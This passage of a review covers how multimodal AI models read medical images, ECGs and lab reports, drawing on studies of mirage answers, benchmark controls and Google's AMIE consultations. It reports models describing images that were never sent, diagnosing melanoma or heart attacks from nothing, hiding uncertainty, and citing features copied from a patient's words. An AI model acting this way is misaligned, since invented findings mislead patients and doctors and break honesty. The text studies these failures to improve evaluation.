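| Misplaced decimal point | A dose of 2.5 mg read as 25 mg | A check for impossible values, though many wrong doses are possible ones |
| Range from another column | A woman's haemoglobin compared with the range for men | The page, or a doctor who knows the usual ranges |
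| Lost unit | Vitamin D of 30, which is low in nmol/L but usually adequate in ng/mL | The missing unit itself, unless the model supplies one |
| Skipped row | One abnormal result is missing | Counting the rows |
| Misspelt name | "Potasium" | Obvious, and usually harmless |

### One wrong digit in a potassium result

Suppose a report gives a patient's potassium as 6.4 mmol/L, with a reference range of 3.5 to 5.1 and an H for high. A model misreads the value as 4.4 and tells the patient the result is normal. A true potassium of 6.4 can disturb the heart's rhythm and needs urgent attention. The opposite error, reading 4.4 as 6.4, would cause a frightening trip to hospital, but a repeat test would correct it.

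A model that misreads one character in a laboratory report can still get a score that looks excellent. If the report lists 20 tests with five fields each, the model gets 99 of the 100 fields right. If the page has 1,500 characters, its character error rate is 0.07%.

The printed H could reveal the mistake. If the model copies it, a simple program can detect that 4.4 is inside the range and shouldn't have an H. If the model works out the flag from its own reading, as MedRepBench requires, it will label 4.4 normal and the program will find no contradiction. A product should therefore copy the printed flag first, then check it against the value and range separately.

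Other documents have similar built-in checks. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a shipping document on which the GLM-OCR model changed a total of $426,370 to $420,370 but correctly copied the same amount written in words. Comparing the two would have caught the error.

### Twenty fields at 95% accuracy

Accuracy per field also overstates how reliably a model reads a whole report. If a model reads each field correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all 20 fields on a report correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The last column repeats the calculation for 44 fields, because *Deep learning-based NLP data pipeline for EHR-scanned document information extraction* found a median of 44 numbers per page in scanned sleep-study reports.

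| Accuracy per field | Average errors in 20 fields | 20-field reports with no error | 44-field pages with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% | 96% |

The best model on the photographed ultrasound reports copied 95% of numbers correctly, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Errors probably cluster on blurred or crowded pages, in which case more reports would be free of errors than the table suggests, and the bad ones would contain several.

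Comparing separate readings can raise accuracy. The system in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reads handwritten cognitive assessments, accepts answers when its outputs agree and sends the rest to a person. As with repeated ECG readings, this can't catch an error that repeats every time, such as a smudged 6 that is always read as a 4.

### Easy to read and hard to doubt

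Printed text is easier to read than skin photographs or ECG tracings because it uses a small set of distinct symbols, and the answer to many questions is on the page word for word. In Google's simulated consultations, Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnosed far more accurately from documents than from ECGs.

Mistakes in reading documents are harder for a patient to notice than mistakes about a photograph. Patients can see for themselves whether a rash has blisters, but they often upload a blood test because they don't understand the numbers, and 4.4 looks as believable to them as 6.4. Pather and colleagues note that when a model can't interpret a field, it leaves a blank, picks the closest plausible answer or invents one, without flagging its uncertainty. Somil and colleagues write that a misread dose reaches the pharmacist "looking exactly like a correct reading".

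However, patients can check a printed number without medical training, unlike an ECG measurement. If a system repeats the test name, value, unit and date before it interprets them, the patient can compare them with the printed report. That works for a few key results, but few people will check all 44 numbers on a page.

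## Correct answers given without using the image

A model that reports the right potassium value has almost certainly read it off the page, because nothing in the question reveals it. Many questions about medical images are easier to guess, sometimes because the wording gives the answer away. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used 452 chest X-ray questions that always named a finding that was present. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received the questions but no X-rays, answered 91.8% correctly.

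A model can also rule out implausible answer options without the image, and the patient's history may be enough for a diagnosis. In the Yale skin study, most of LLaVA-Med's correct answers seem to have come from the referring doctors' notes. A model can therefore score well on a medical image benchmark without interpreting the images, so researchers need controls with no image and with mismatched images.

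### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to leading models with no image attached. One asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The team counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty, as judged by GPT-5. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked about the form of a skin lesion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a scaly plaque more than 1 cm across, in line with the textbook definition.

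The problem got worse when the team gave the models a common instruction to base their statements on the visual evidence. Most of the models then produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time.

The invented findings were often alarming. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, including ECGs and moles, 200 times each without attaching an image. It often refused or answered "normal", but it also often diagnosed melanoma or a heart attack with ST elevation. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. An app could send the same message after a failed upload, and the patient would receive a diagnosis based on no image. The models' own chat apps detected missing images more often than the developer interfaces did, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

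*Hearsay* (2026) found that the diagnoses three leading models invented without an image varied with the demographic details in the prompt. In the case where those details mattered most, Claude acknowledged the missing image in its explanations for 66% of its invented diagnoses. That warning would not reach the patient or doctor if software passed on only the diagnosis field.

### Benchmark scores with and without images

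Asadi and colleagues then ran standard benchmarks with the images removed and the prompts unchanged. Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. The table shows two of the medical benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM (exam-style questions with clinical images) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images). The no-image percentages come from the published counts of correct answers.

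| Model | MedXpertQA-MM, no image | MedXpertQA-MM, with image | MicroVQA, no image | MicroVQA, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 44.9% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 32.1% | 68.8% |

Both benchmarks offer five options, so random guessing would score 20%. All three models did much better than that without the images. The team states that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro's figures here contradict this, since images added 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA. The counts may come from a separate run.

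The share of its accuracy that a model keeps without images is also misleading when guessing is easy. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images could keep about 71% of that score by guessing at random, since random guesses are right about half the time.

Without the image, GPT-5.1 did better when Asadi and colleagues simply asked the question than when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. This held on both medical benchmarks and on MMMU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, where simply asking was better in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equal in 2. They suggest that a model that isn't told the image is missing answers as if it were there, and uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They infer this from the answers alone. The instruction to guess also asked for a reason, so the change in wording may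 explain some of the difference. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess, then delete the questions it gets right, will probably leave in many that it can answer without the image.

To test how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from the text alone, researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 of its chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, the model beat every leading multimodal model tested and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. It had learned how that benchmark's writers phrase right and wrong options, so its score doesn't prove that the leading models used the same clues.

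Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method that deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA. These drops exaggerate the problem because B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by chance. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models included in the cleaning.

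### Why training can leave the habit in place

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that ordinary training does little to discourage a model from ignoring images.

1. During training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer. Its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is low if it gave the correct answer a high probability.
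2. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest possible loss depends on how well the question alone predicts the answer. For a model that uses the image, it depends on how well the question and image together predict the answer.
3. The difference between these two losses is the information that the image adds once the question is known. In mathematical notation it is I(A; V | Q), where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question.
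4. If the question predicts the answer almost as well alone, this difference is close to zero. The model that ignores the image then has nearly the same loss as the one that reads it, and more data of the same kind won't separate them.

Suppose every training question has a yes-or-no answer that the image fully determines. If half the answers are "yes", a model that ignores the image has an average penalty of 1 bit per question, while a model that reads it perfectly has none. If 95% are "yes", the penalty for ignoring the image falls to 0.29 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08. Medical datasets can easily be lopsided in this way, because people tend to collect and ask about images that show something abnormal.

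The same tendency may explain the invented diseases. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering when it should decline. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies the question, which is often abnormal.

The mathematics in the four steps is sound, but it concerns the best possible model of each kind, so it can't show which kind training will produce. Even a small penalty for ignoring the image means that perfect training would favour the model that reads it. The team's explanation for why real training might not is that the language part of the model has already learned a great deal before it sees any images. The account of invented images is also an assumption about how models fill in missing information.

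To measure how often text was enough, the team also gave 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, half of them medical, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite without the images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly. Lucky guesses inflate this figure because only one model had to be right. On multiple-choice questions the rate was 61%, lower than the 70% that five random guessers would achieve, partly because the models sometimes declined or returned nothing. The best evidence that text can be enough is the 17.5% rate on open-ended questions, which are very hard to guess correctly.

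Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that models can reach correct answers without using the image in two ways. They either answer from the text and ignore the visual input, or form something like a false image internally and answer from that. Cleaning up the questions would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models while an image was present, to pick out answers that barely changed when the researchers removed the image. On radiology questions, the classifiers were right 72 to 75% of the time using activity in the models' main processing stream, compared with 59 to 62% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the answers. This suggests that the models' internal activity carries some information about whether they are using the image. The evidence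 for two separate mechanisms is weaker. It comes mainly from differences between benchmarks, and Ben-Levi and colleagues call the idea a hypothesis. Their labels are also imperfect, because a model could read an image correctly and happen to give the same answer without it.

### Ignoring an ECG and benefiting from any ECG

In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) gave models a text record of each emergency patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results, along with an image of the patient's ECG. The models predicted whether the patient would need intensive care and whether the patient would deteriorate within 24 hours, for example by needing a ventilator. The researchers repeated the test with the same text but no ECG, and again with the same text and the ECG of a patient who had a different outcome.

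They use "ECG neglect" for cases where a patient's own ECG gives no better predictions than no image or another patient's ECG. In "ECG confusion", the patient's own ECG improves predictions compared with no image, but another patient's ECG improves them at least as much. With only a no-image control, ECG confusion would look like evidence that the model reads ECGs.

Four open models, tested without extra training, did not consistently score higher when given the patient's own ECG. On the intensive care task, all four scored slightly lower with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's. MedGemma 1.5 scored higher with an ECG than without one, but no higher with the patient's own than with another patient's. On the deterioration task, the two Qwen models scored higher with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's or none.

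These results are weaker evidence of a reading failure than they appear. Qwen3.5-4B scored about 52 to 53% at predicting intensive care in all three conditions, where guessing scores 50%, so it was hardly using the text either. An ECG might also add little to this prediction, even if read perfectly.

The proposed fix shows that the images contained useful information. Liang and colleagues left Qwen3.5-4B unchanged and trained four "visual prompts", lists of numbers that enter the model alongside the image tokens. They blocked the text tokens from using these prompts directly, so the prompts could influence the answer only through the image. They first trained the prompts to predict outcomes, then to make the correct outcome more likely with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this method with that of LoRA, a common method that trains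 small additions to the model's layers.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Patient's own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, no extra training | 52.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| Intensive care, LoRA | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Intensive care, visual prompts | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Deterioration, LoRA | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Deterioration, visual prompts | 67.5% | 62.1% | 55.6% |

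With visual prompts, the model was 16.5 points more accurate at predicting intensive care when given the right patient's ECG than when given the wrong one, and about 5.5 points more accurate at predicting deterioration. But LoRA made better predictions on both tasks while barely using the ECG, so a hospital that only wanted to know who would need intensive care would be better off with LoRA. Part of the gap also comes from lower accuracy with the wrong ECG. On deterioration, the second stage of training raised accuracy by about 4 points with the right ECG and lowered it by about 1.6 points with the wrong one. A model that depends on the ECG becomes less accurate if someone attaches the wrong patient's tracing, whereas the LoRA version would hardly be affected.

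### Newer models and erased lesions

Newer models seem much better at detecting blank images. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. All nine responded to a plain grey image with a request for a better one every time. The instructions explicitly allowed this response, but those in Asadi and colleagues' study did not, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

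A subtler test was much harder. The researchers took 219 images with a marked lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and used software to make the lesion look like the surrounding tissue. As a control, they edited an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. A model that relies on the lesion should change its answer only when the lesion disappears.

| Model | Images with the lesion answered correctly | Erased lesions still reported | Finding reported on unedited images without a lesion |
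|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |

The three models have nearly equal scores in the first column, the kind benchmarks usually report, but their scores in the second column differ by up to 18 points.

Some of the erased lesions may still have been visible. Specialists who didn't know which images had been edited reported the finding in 16 of 36 images from which it had been erased. But in the 20 images they judged clear, the nine models still reported it 43% of the time. Some questions also asked only whether there was "an abnormality", and the image may still have contained another one. The images were colonoscopies and scans, not skin photographs or ECGs, but the same method would work well on a photograph of a mole.

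### Context and real perception

Doctors routinely use context, so it is good practice for a model to suspect scabies from a patient's history, as AMIE did before it saw a photograph. Testing a model without the history can therefore underestimate how useful it would be in a clinic.

The harm comes when a model infers a sign from the patient's history but reports seeing it in the image. Suppose the history makes a disease 50% likely, and seeing a sign that is six times as common in people with the disease than in people without it would raise that to 86%. If the model reports the sign only because the history suggested it, the probability should stay at 50%, but a doctor who trusts the report will count the history twice and raise it to 86%.

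There is also good evidence that models do use images. Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images". Ahmed and colleagues' five models were much more accurate with images in some domains and barely more accurate in others. The accuracies below are averages across the five models.

| Benchmark | Without image | With image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 12% | 89% | 77 |
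| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| PathVQA (tissue samples) | 28% | 46% | 18 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 41% | 43% | 1 |

No model could guess most of the answers in DocVQA, so a gain of 77 points is strong evidence that a model is reading the image. The gain also fits the finding that general models read printed laboratory reports far better than ECGs.

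The small gains at the bottom are less conclusive. Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from images on MedXpertQA-MM in the Stanford test, compared with an average of 1 point here. Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens, which cut off long ones and may have prevented the models from working through difficult questions. The gain depends on the model and the test conditions as well as the benchmark, so a figure from one study may not hold in another.

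### Two controls and the gain from the image

A sound test uses the same questions, identically worded, under three conditions: with the right image, with no image, and with another patient's image. The no-image control measures how well the model can answer from the text alone, and the mismatched image shows whether the model needs the right image or does as well with any image. Oh and colleagues ran both controls on ECG diagnosis, and Liang and colleagues ran both on emergency patients, but most of the skin, ECG and document studies covered so far ran neither.

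The no-image control is becoming less informative on its own. If a model declines to answer without an image, as the newest ones often do, its no-image accuracy falls to zero. Its entire score with the image then looks like a gain from the image, even if most of its answers came from the text. Using a mismatched image avoids this problem if the model doesn't notice the swap. The questions can also be given to a text-only model, as Lotfinia and colleagues did.

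Replacing an image with another patient's can show whether a model uses the image, but only if the two patients have different correct answers. In PTB-XL, 44% of the ECGs are normal, so a random swap would often replace one normal ECG with another, and a model that read both correctly would give the same answer twice.

Lotfinia and colleagues used two swaps to test whether models' correct answers depended on the image. They replaced each chest X-ray with one from another patient who matched the first on whether the finding was present, then with one from a patient who did not match. A model that reads X-rays should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. Gemma 4 26B changed 22% of its correct answers after the first and 54% after the second, so it was using the image, though not reliably. Mistral Small 4 changed 14% and 15%, so its answers did not follow what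 the X-ray showed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question.

Researchers should publish how much the image improves a model's score alongside the score itself. For the Yale hospital cases, that would mean also testing each model on the notes alone and on the notes with another patient's photographs. The comparison would show whether a skin model that scores well in a clinic is using the photographs or relying on the referral letter.

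## What a misread image does to a diagnostic conversation

When researchers test a model on isolated images, each misreading counts as one wrong answer. In a consultation, the system goes on to use the misreading, which can change the question it asks next, the diagnosis it ranks first and how it explains that diagnosis to the patient. But the patient's later answers may also reveal the mistake.

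### How AMIE uses a picture

Saab and colleagues added a control program, which they call state-aware reasoning, to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The resulting system, AMIE, takes the patient's history, then presents a diagnosis and plan, then answers the patient's questions. It keeps notes that the patient doesn't see, containing a profile of the patient, a list of "knowledge gaps" and a provisional differential diagnosis. The program uses these notes to choose the next question.

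The table shows one picture's path through a consultation. The last column is inferred from the design, because the team did not measure how errors spread.

| Step | What AMIE does | What a misreading does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions the patient and drafts a list of diagnoses | Nothing yet, though the draft may colour what the model reports from the picture |
| 2 | Asks for a photograph, tracing or document, and for another angle or better light if needed | A better picture can prevent the error |
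| 3 | Describes the main features, such as a rash's form, colour and distribution or an ECG's rate, rhythm and intervals | The error enters here |
| 4 | Updates its notes and its list | The wrong diagnosis moves up |
| 5 | Asks questions to fill the remaining gaps | An answer can contradict the error, if a question touches on it |
| 6 | Asks questions meant to support or refute the listed diagnoses | A second chance, mainly for diagnoses still on the list |
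| 7 | Presents 5 to 10 diagnoses and cites the findings behind them | Patients can object to a false statement about their own skin, but hardly to one about their ECG |
| 8 | Writes a summary that lists the image findings | A doctor can compare the list with the picture |

Step 4 can make an error hard to undo. In the scabies consultation, AMIE listed the lack of a photograph as a knowledge gap in its notes. Once the patient sent one, AMIE marked the gap as resolved and raised its confidence in scabies. It would also have marked the gap as resolved if it had misread the photograph. The photograph stays in the conversation history, so a later step could still contradict the first description, but Saab and colleagues describe no step that rechecks that description. They acknowledge that the fixed phases can be too rigid when something important, such as an allergy, comes up after AMIE has presented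 its plan.

### One question that undoes most of the damage

The ring-shaped rash from the earlier example shows how step 5 can work. The model missed the scale on the rash's edge, so its probability for granuloma annulare rose to 53%, and its probability for ringworm, the more likely diagnosis, fell to 19%. Suppose AMIE asks whether the skin flakes when scratched, and the patient says yes. Assume that 80% of patients with ringworm or eczema would say yes, along with 10% of those with granuloma annulare and half of everyone else. Ringworm then becomes the most likely diagnosis again at 40%, and granuloma annulare drops to 14%.

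The correction is only partial, because reading the scale correctly as well would put ringworm at 64%. It also depends on AMIE asking about flaking. Asking whether the patient has other smooth rings would not expose the error. If AMIE has already told the patient that the edge looks smooth, the patient may defer to that description.

Patients often describe the decisive feature before they send a picture. In one sample consultation, a woman describes small, smooth bumps on her forearm, each with a tiny dent in the middle. That is the textbook description of molluscum contagiosum, a usually harmless viral infection. When she sends a photograph, AMIE replies that the bumps "do indeed have that characteristic central indentation". It may have seen the dents, or it may have repeated what she had typed. The physician who took the same case asked for the photograph first, but still suggested molluscum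 based on her description and wanted a closer look. Both reached the right diagnosis, but that is little evidence of how well either read the photograph.

### AMIE against primary care physicians

Google compared AMIE with doctors in a study that Saab and colleagues released as a preprint in May 2025 and *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. According to the preprint, actors played patients in 105 scenarios built around skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents. Each scenario had two text-chat consultations, one with AMIE and the other with one of 19 primary care physicians from India and Canada. The actors did not know which was which. After each consultation, AMIE or the physician submitted three to ten diagnoses, a management plan and a list of image findings. Three specialists then assessed each consultation, drawn from a group of 18 in dermatology, cardiology and internal medicine.

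The team deliberately used images that were hard to read. It chose images with ambiguous diagnostic labels from SCIN and PTB-XL, and specialists checked that a confident diagnosis needed both the image and the history. In half of the ECG and document scenarios, the actors sent a smartphone photograph of a computer screen. Some cases were normal. The histories were written afterwards to fit the images, so they may not match what the real patients experienced.

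AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians' at every length from one to ten, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The specialists also preferred AMIE on 7 of 9 measures of image handling and 29 of 32 others, such as history-taking.

When each kind of image was analysed separately, AMIE's lead over doctors in diagnostic accuracy was statistically significant only for clinical documents. It was also ahead on ECGs and skin photographs, but by margins that chance could explain. Each kind of image appeared in only some of the 105 scenarios, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage on these two, but there may not be one. General models read documents better than ECGs or skin photographs, so the evidence that AMIE beats doctors is strongest where perception is least of a problem.

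The specialists rated AMIE's image interpretation as more accurate than the physicians' in all three fields. Their scale penalized omitted findings as well as wrong ones, and AMIE wrote long, systematic answers. In the molluscum case, the physician never described the photograph to the patient. A doctor who sees a feature but doesn't write it down would get the same score as one who missed it.

The physicians were also working in an unfamiliar setting without their usual tools, and Saab and Freyberg acknowledge that the study therefore under-represents clinicians' expertise. Typing to a stranger is slow, and a doctor who asks fewer questions has fewer chances to correct a misread image.

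### Poor images and invented findings

Saab and colleagues also examined the effect of poor or misread images by grouping the consultations according to the specialists' ratings and comparing top-3 accuracy. They published the results as a chart, without the numbers.

- When specialists judged the image quality to be low, AMIE and the physicians both became less accurate, but AMIE's accuracy fell significantly less.
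- When the consultation included a hallucinated finding, both again became less accurate, and the physicians' accuracy fell significantly more.
- When the specialists judged that the picture had properly informed the reasoning, both became more accurate, by similar amounts.

AMIE and the physicians had statistically indistinguishable rates of reporting findings that weren't in the picture. They differed in what happened after a misreading, and Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's structured reasoning may help it recover.

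That is plausible, but the system may instead get most of its diagnosis from the conversation, in which case it would lose little accuracy when an image is blurred or misread. The chart would look the same whether the system recovered from its errors or ignored the image. Repeating the consultations with no image, or with another patient's image, would help to separate these explanations, but the team reports neither control.

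Saab and colleagues argue that the pictures must have mattered, because accuracy fell when they were poor or misused. This is some evidence, but the consultations being compared may differ in other ways. An ambiguous case can be hard to photograph and hard to diagnose for the same reason. AMIE and the physicians also didn't necessarily invent findings in the same scenarios. The specialists could see the correct diagnosis when they gave their ratings, so they may have looked harder for invented findings in consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis.

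### The same pictures with better questions

Google's simulated consultations show more clearly what conversation adds. The table compares the scores given earlier for plain Gemini 2.0 Flash with those of the same model using AMIE's state-aware reasoning. A language model graded both.

| Cases | Correct diagnosis first, plain model | Correct diagnosis first, AMIE | Correct in first ten, plain model | Correct in first ten, AMIE |
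|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 89% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| PAD-UFES-20 skin photographs | 75% | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| SCIN skin photographs | 49% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| PTB-XL ECGs | 20% | 28% | 46% | 61% |

The underlying model was the same, so most of the improvement probably came from asking better questions and making better use of the answers. Some may have come from reading the images better, since AMIE's program makes the model describe each picture in detail before going on.

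Conversation raised the share of ECG cases with the right diagnosis among the first ten by 15 points, the largest gain in the table. But AMIE put the right diagnosis first in only 28% of cases, even though Gemini had generated the patients' symptoms to fit the ECG. Questions can reveal almost nothing about some ECG diagnoses. First-degree AV block, for example, usually causes no symptoms.

The automated grader found hallucinations in 4% of AMIE's document consultations and in no more than 1% of the others. These rates don't measure how often AMIE misread an image, because the grader's instructions did not include comparing AMIE's description with the image. The grader looked for details the patient had never given, mistaken assumptions, nonexistent medicines and claims of access to patient databases.

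A second experiment compared the plain model working from the images alone with the full AMIE system, which had both images and conversation. AMIE was more accurate on all four sets of cases, and the improvement on PAD-UFES-20 was large. The gain may not come from the conversation alone, because AMIE also had its reasoning program. The experiment also didn't test AMIE with the conversation but no images, so it can't show how much the images added.

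### Higher accuracy without better reading

A hypothetical example shows why that missing condition matters. Suppose a system reads the image correctly for 60% of patients. It reaches the right diagnosis 90% of the time after a correct reading and 30% of the time after a misreading. Its developers then improve its history-taking, but not its image reading, so that it reaches the right diagnosis after 50% of misreadings.

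| Out of 100 patients | Right diagnosis after a correct reading (60 patients) | Right diagnosis after a misreading (40 patients) | Right diagnosis overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Better history-taking | 54 | 20 | 74 |

Eight more patients get the right diagnosis, but anyone who sees only the last column could wrongly attribute this benefit to better image reading. Without the change in history-taking, the system would have needed to read 73% of images correctly to reach the same total.

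Better conversation also reduces how much diagnostic accuracy improves when the system reads more images correctly. In the original system, reading ten more images correctly out of 100 would add six correct diagnoses (10 × (90% − 30%)). After the conversation improved, it would add four (10 × (90% − 50%)). A team that judges its work by diagnostic accuracy alone would therefore have less and less reason to improve image reading.

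In the improved system, 20 of the 74 correct diagnoses (27%) followed a misreading, up from 12 of 66 (18%) in the original. These patients get the right diagnosis, but the explanation may cite something that isn't in their picture. If the false finding goes into the medical record, the next doctor may rely on it for a different decision.

A picture can make the diagnosis worse. Suppose the original system would have been right 55% of the time from the conversation alone. Adding the picture would then raise its accuracy to 66%. But if the system read fewer than 42% of images correctly, its accuracy would fall below 55%, and patients would on average do better not to share the picture. Google's study had no conversation-only condition, so its results can't show whether ECGs raise or lower AMIE's accuracy.

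The example treats reading the image and questioning the patient as independent, which is too simple. Patients whose images are hard to read may also be hard to diagnose by any other means, and better questions would then lead to the right diagnosis for fewer of them.

### Video consultations

Google's 2026 video study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, comes close to a real version of the example. It describes a version of AMIE built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three parts that run at the same time. One talks to the patient using only the last five seconds of video. Another plans the consultation. The third, the perception agent, watches a longer stretch and keeps a running list of what it has seen and heard, so a cough in the first minute is still listed in the eighth. A wrong observation could presumably stay on the list too.

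Fifteen actors played 100 scenarios with AMIE by video, AMIE by text and one of ten primary care physicians by video. The physicians kept their cameras off because AMIE had no face to show. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of video consultations, compared with 77% for the physicians. The correct diagnosis was among the first three in 98% of AMIE's video consultations and 90% of the physicians', a difference that could be due to chance.

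AMIE's perception was much weaker. On short clips, each with a single question or cue, the full system scored 59%, compared with 42% for the talking part alone, and nearly all of that gain came from the perception agent. The system scored 75% on clips about skin, 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes. The 59% is not the share of cues that AMIE caught in the consultations, because the tests also graded reasoning and responses, and the developers chose them partly to find weak spots. Despite large gaps in what it could see, AMIE diagnosed nine patients in ten correctly.

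The text version is even stronger evidence that conversation can compensate. It could not see the patients, yet its diagnoses and management plans were about as good as the video version's. Video helped mainly with observation and examination. A separate panel of 20 primary care physicians used checklists to score these skills, and gave AMIE 74% of the marks and the physicians who had held the consultations 47%. Many of the consulting physicians relied on questions instead of asking patients to perform movements on camera.

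However, the scenarios favoured conversation. They covered only conditions that an actor can imitate, which excluded skin disease. The team also did not design the cases so that text alone would be insufficient, and it suggests that scores were already close to the maximum. The team thinks video will matter most when the patient's words and the picture disagree, for example when someone names one medicine while holding up the bottle of another.

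A model may also detect a problem without acting on it. In some of the short tests, AMIE correctly noticed poor sound quality but didn't ask the patient to fix it. During one consultation, a patient moved the left knee during an examination of the right, and AMIE carried on.

None of this involved real patients. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) mentions a feasibility study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but that study tested the text-based system. A nationwide randomised study with the virtual care company Included Health is under way.

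### Stopping at the first finding

A conversation is most likely to correct a misreading if the system expresses some doubt, because doubt is a reason to ask for another picture. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic X-rays, to seven systems through their public apps and websites, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the 224 answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 answers (21%) passed. In the 177 that failed, no system mentioned being unsure, asked for better images or declined to answer.

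Many failures occurred because the systems tended to find one abnormality, report it and stop. One X-ray showed fractures in the thigh bone and the kneecap, and only two of the seven systems identified both. On a hip X-ray, all seven missed the same hidden second fracture. Radiologists make this mistake too, and call it satisfaction of search.

In a consultation, a partial reading may be harder to correct than a wrong one, because a patient may object to a false statement about their rash but has nothing to object to in a true statement that leaves something out. AMIE's notes would mark the information gap as resolved in either case. AMIE is instructed to describe a fixed set of features, such as each part of an ECG, which should help but won't catch a finding that isn't on the list.

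*ClinEdge* also shows that relying on the patient's history can interfere with how a model reads an image. In one case, Sharma and colleagues paired an image with a history written to contradict it. All seven systems chose the correct option, but three still failed because they changed their reading of the image to fit the history or stopped reading it independently. In the Yale skin study, referring doctors' notes similarly turned some of GPT-4.1's right answers into wrong ones. Relying on the history can help a model reach the right diagnosis after misreading an image, but it can also lead the model to discard a correct reading.

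A second opinion from another company's model may not help much, because most of the systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

These results are a poor guide to everyday error rates. The team picked cases it expected to defeat the models, and it had no physicians take the test for comparison. Each system had one turn and couldn't ask the patient anything, so the study measures misreadings before a conversation could correct them. The team may also sell evaluations on the unpublished cases, which gives it an interest in the test being seen as difficult. The images were mostly X-rays, so the study doesn't show whether models stop as early on a rash or an ECG.

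### Decisions that rest on the image alone

One view is that perception is a hard limit. Saab and colleagues write that without it, even the most sophisticated conversational system would be restricted in how it could use images. The ECG results support this view, since a better conversation raised first-choice accuracy only from 20% to 28%.

On the other view, a picture is one of several sources of information. Google's earlier study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), found AMIE more accurate than primary care physicians across 159 text-only scenarios. The video researchers also cite clinical literature suggesting that the history alone establishes the diagnosis in the vast majority of outpatient visits.

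Both can be right, because they are about different decisions. One way to tell these decisions apart is to imagine two patients who would give identical answers to every question. If they need different treatments, and only the picture shows which patient needs which, conversation cannot make up for a misreading. The table applies this test to some typical decisions, and its judgements are rough.

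| Decision | What questions can recover | How far it rests on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to treat for scabies | Itching at night, itchy relatives | Little |
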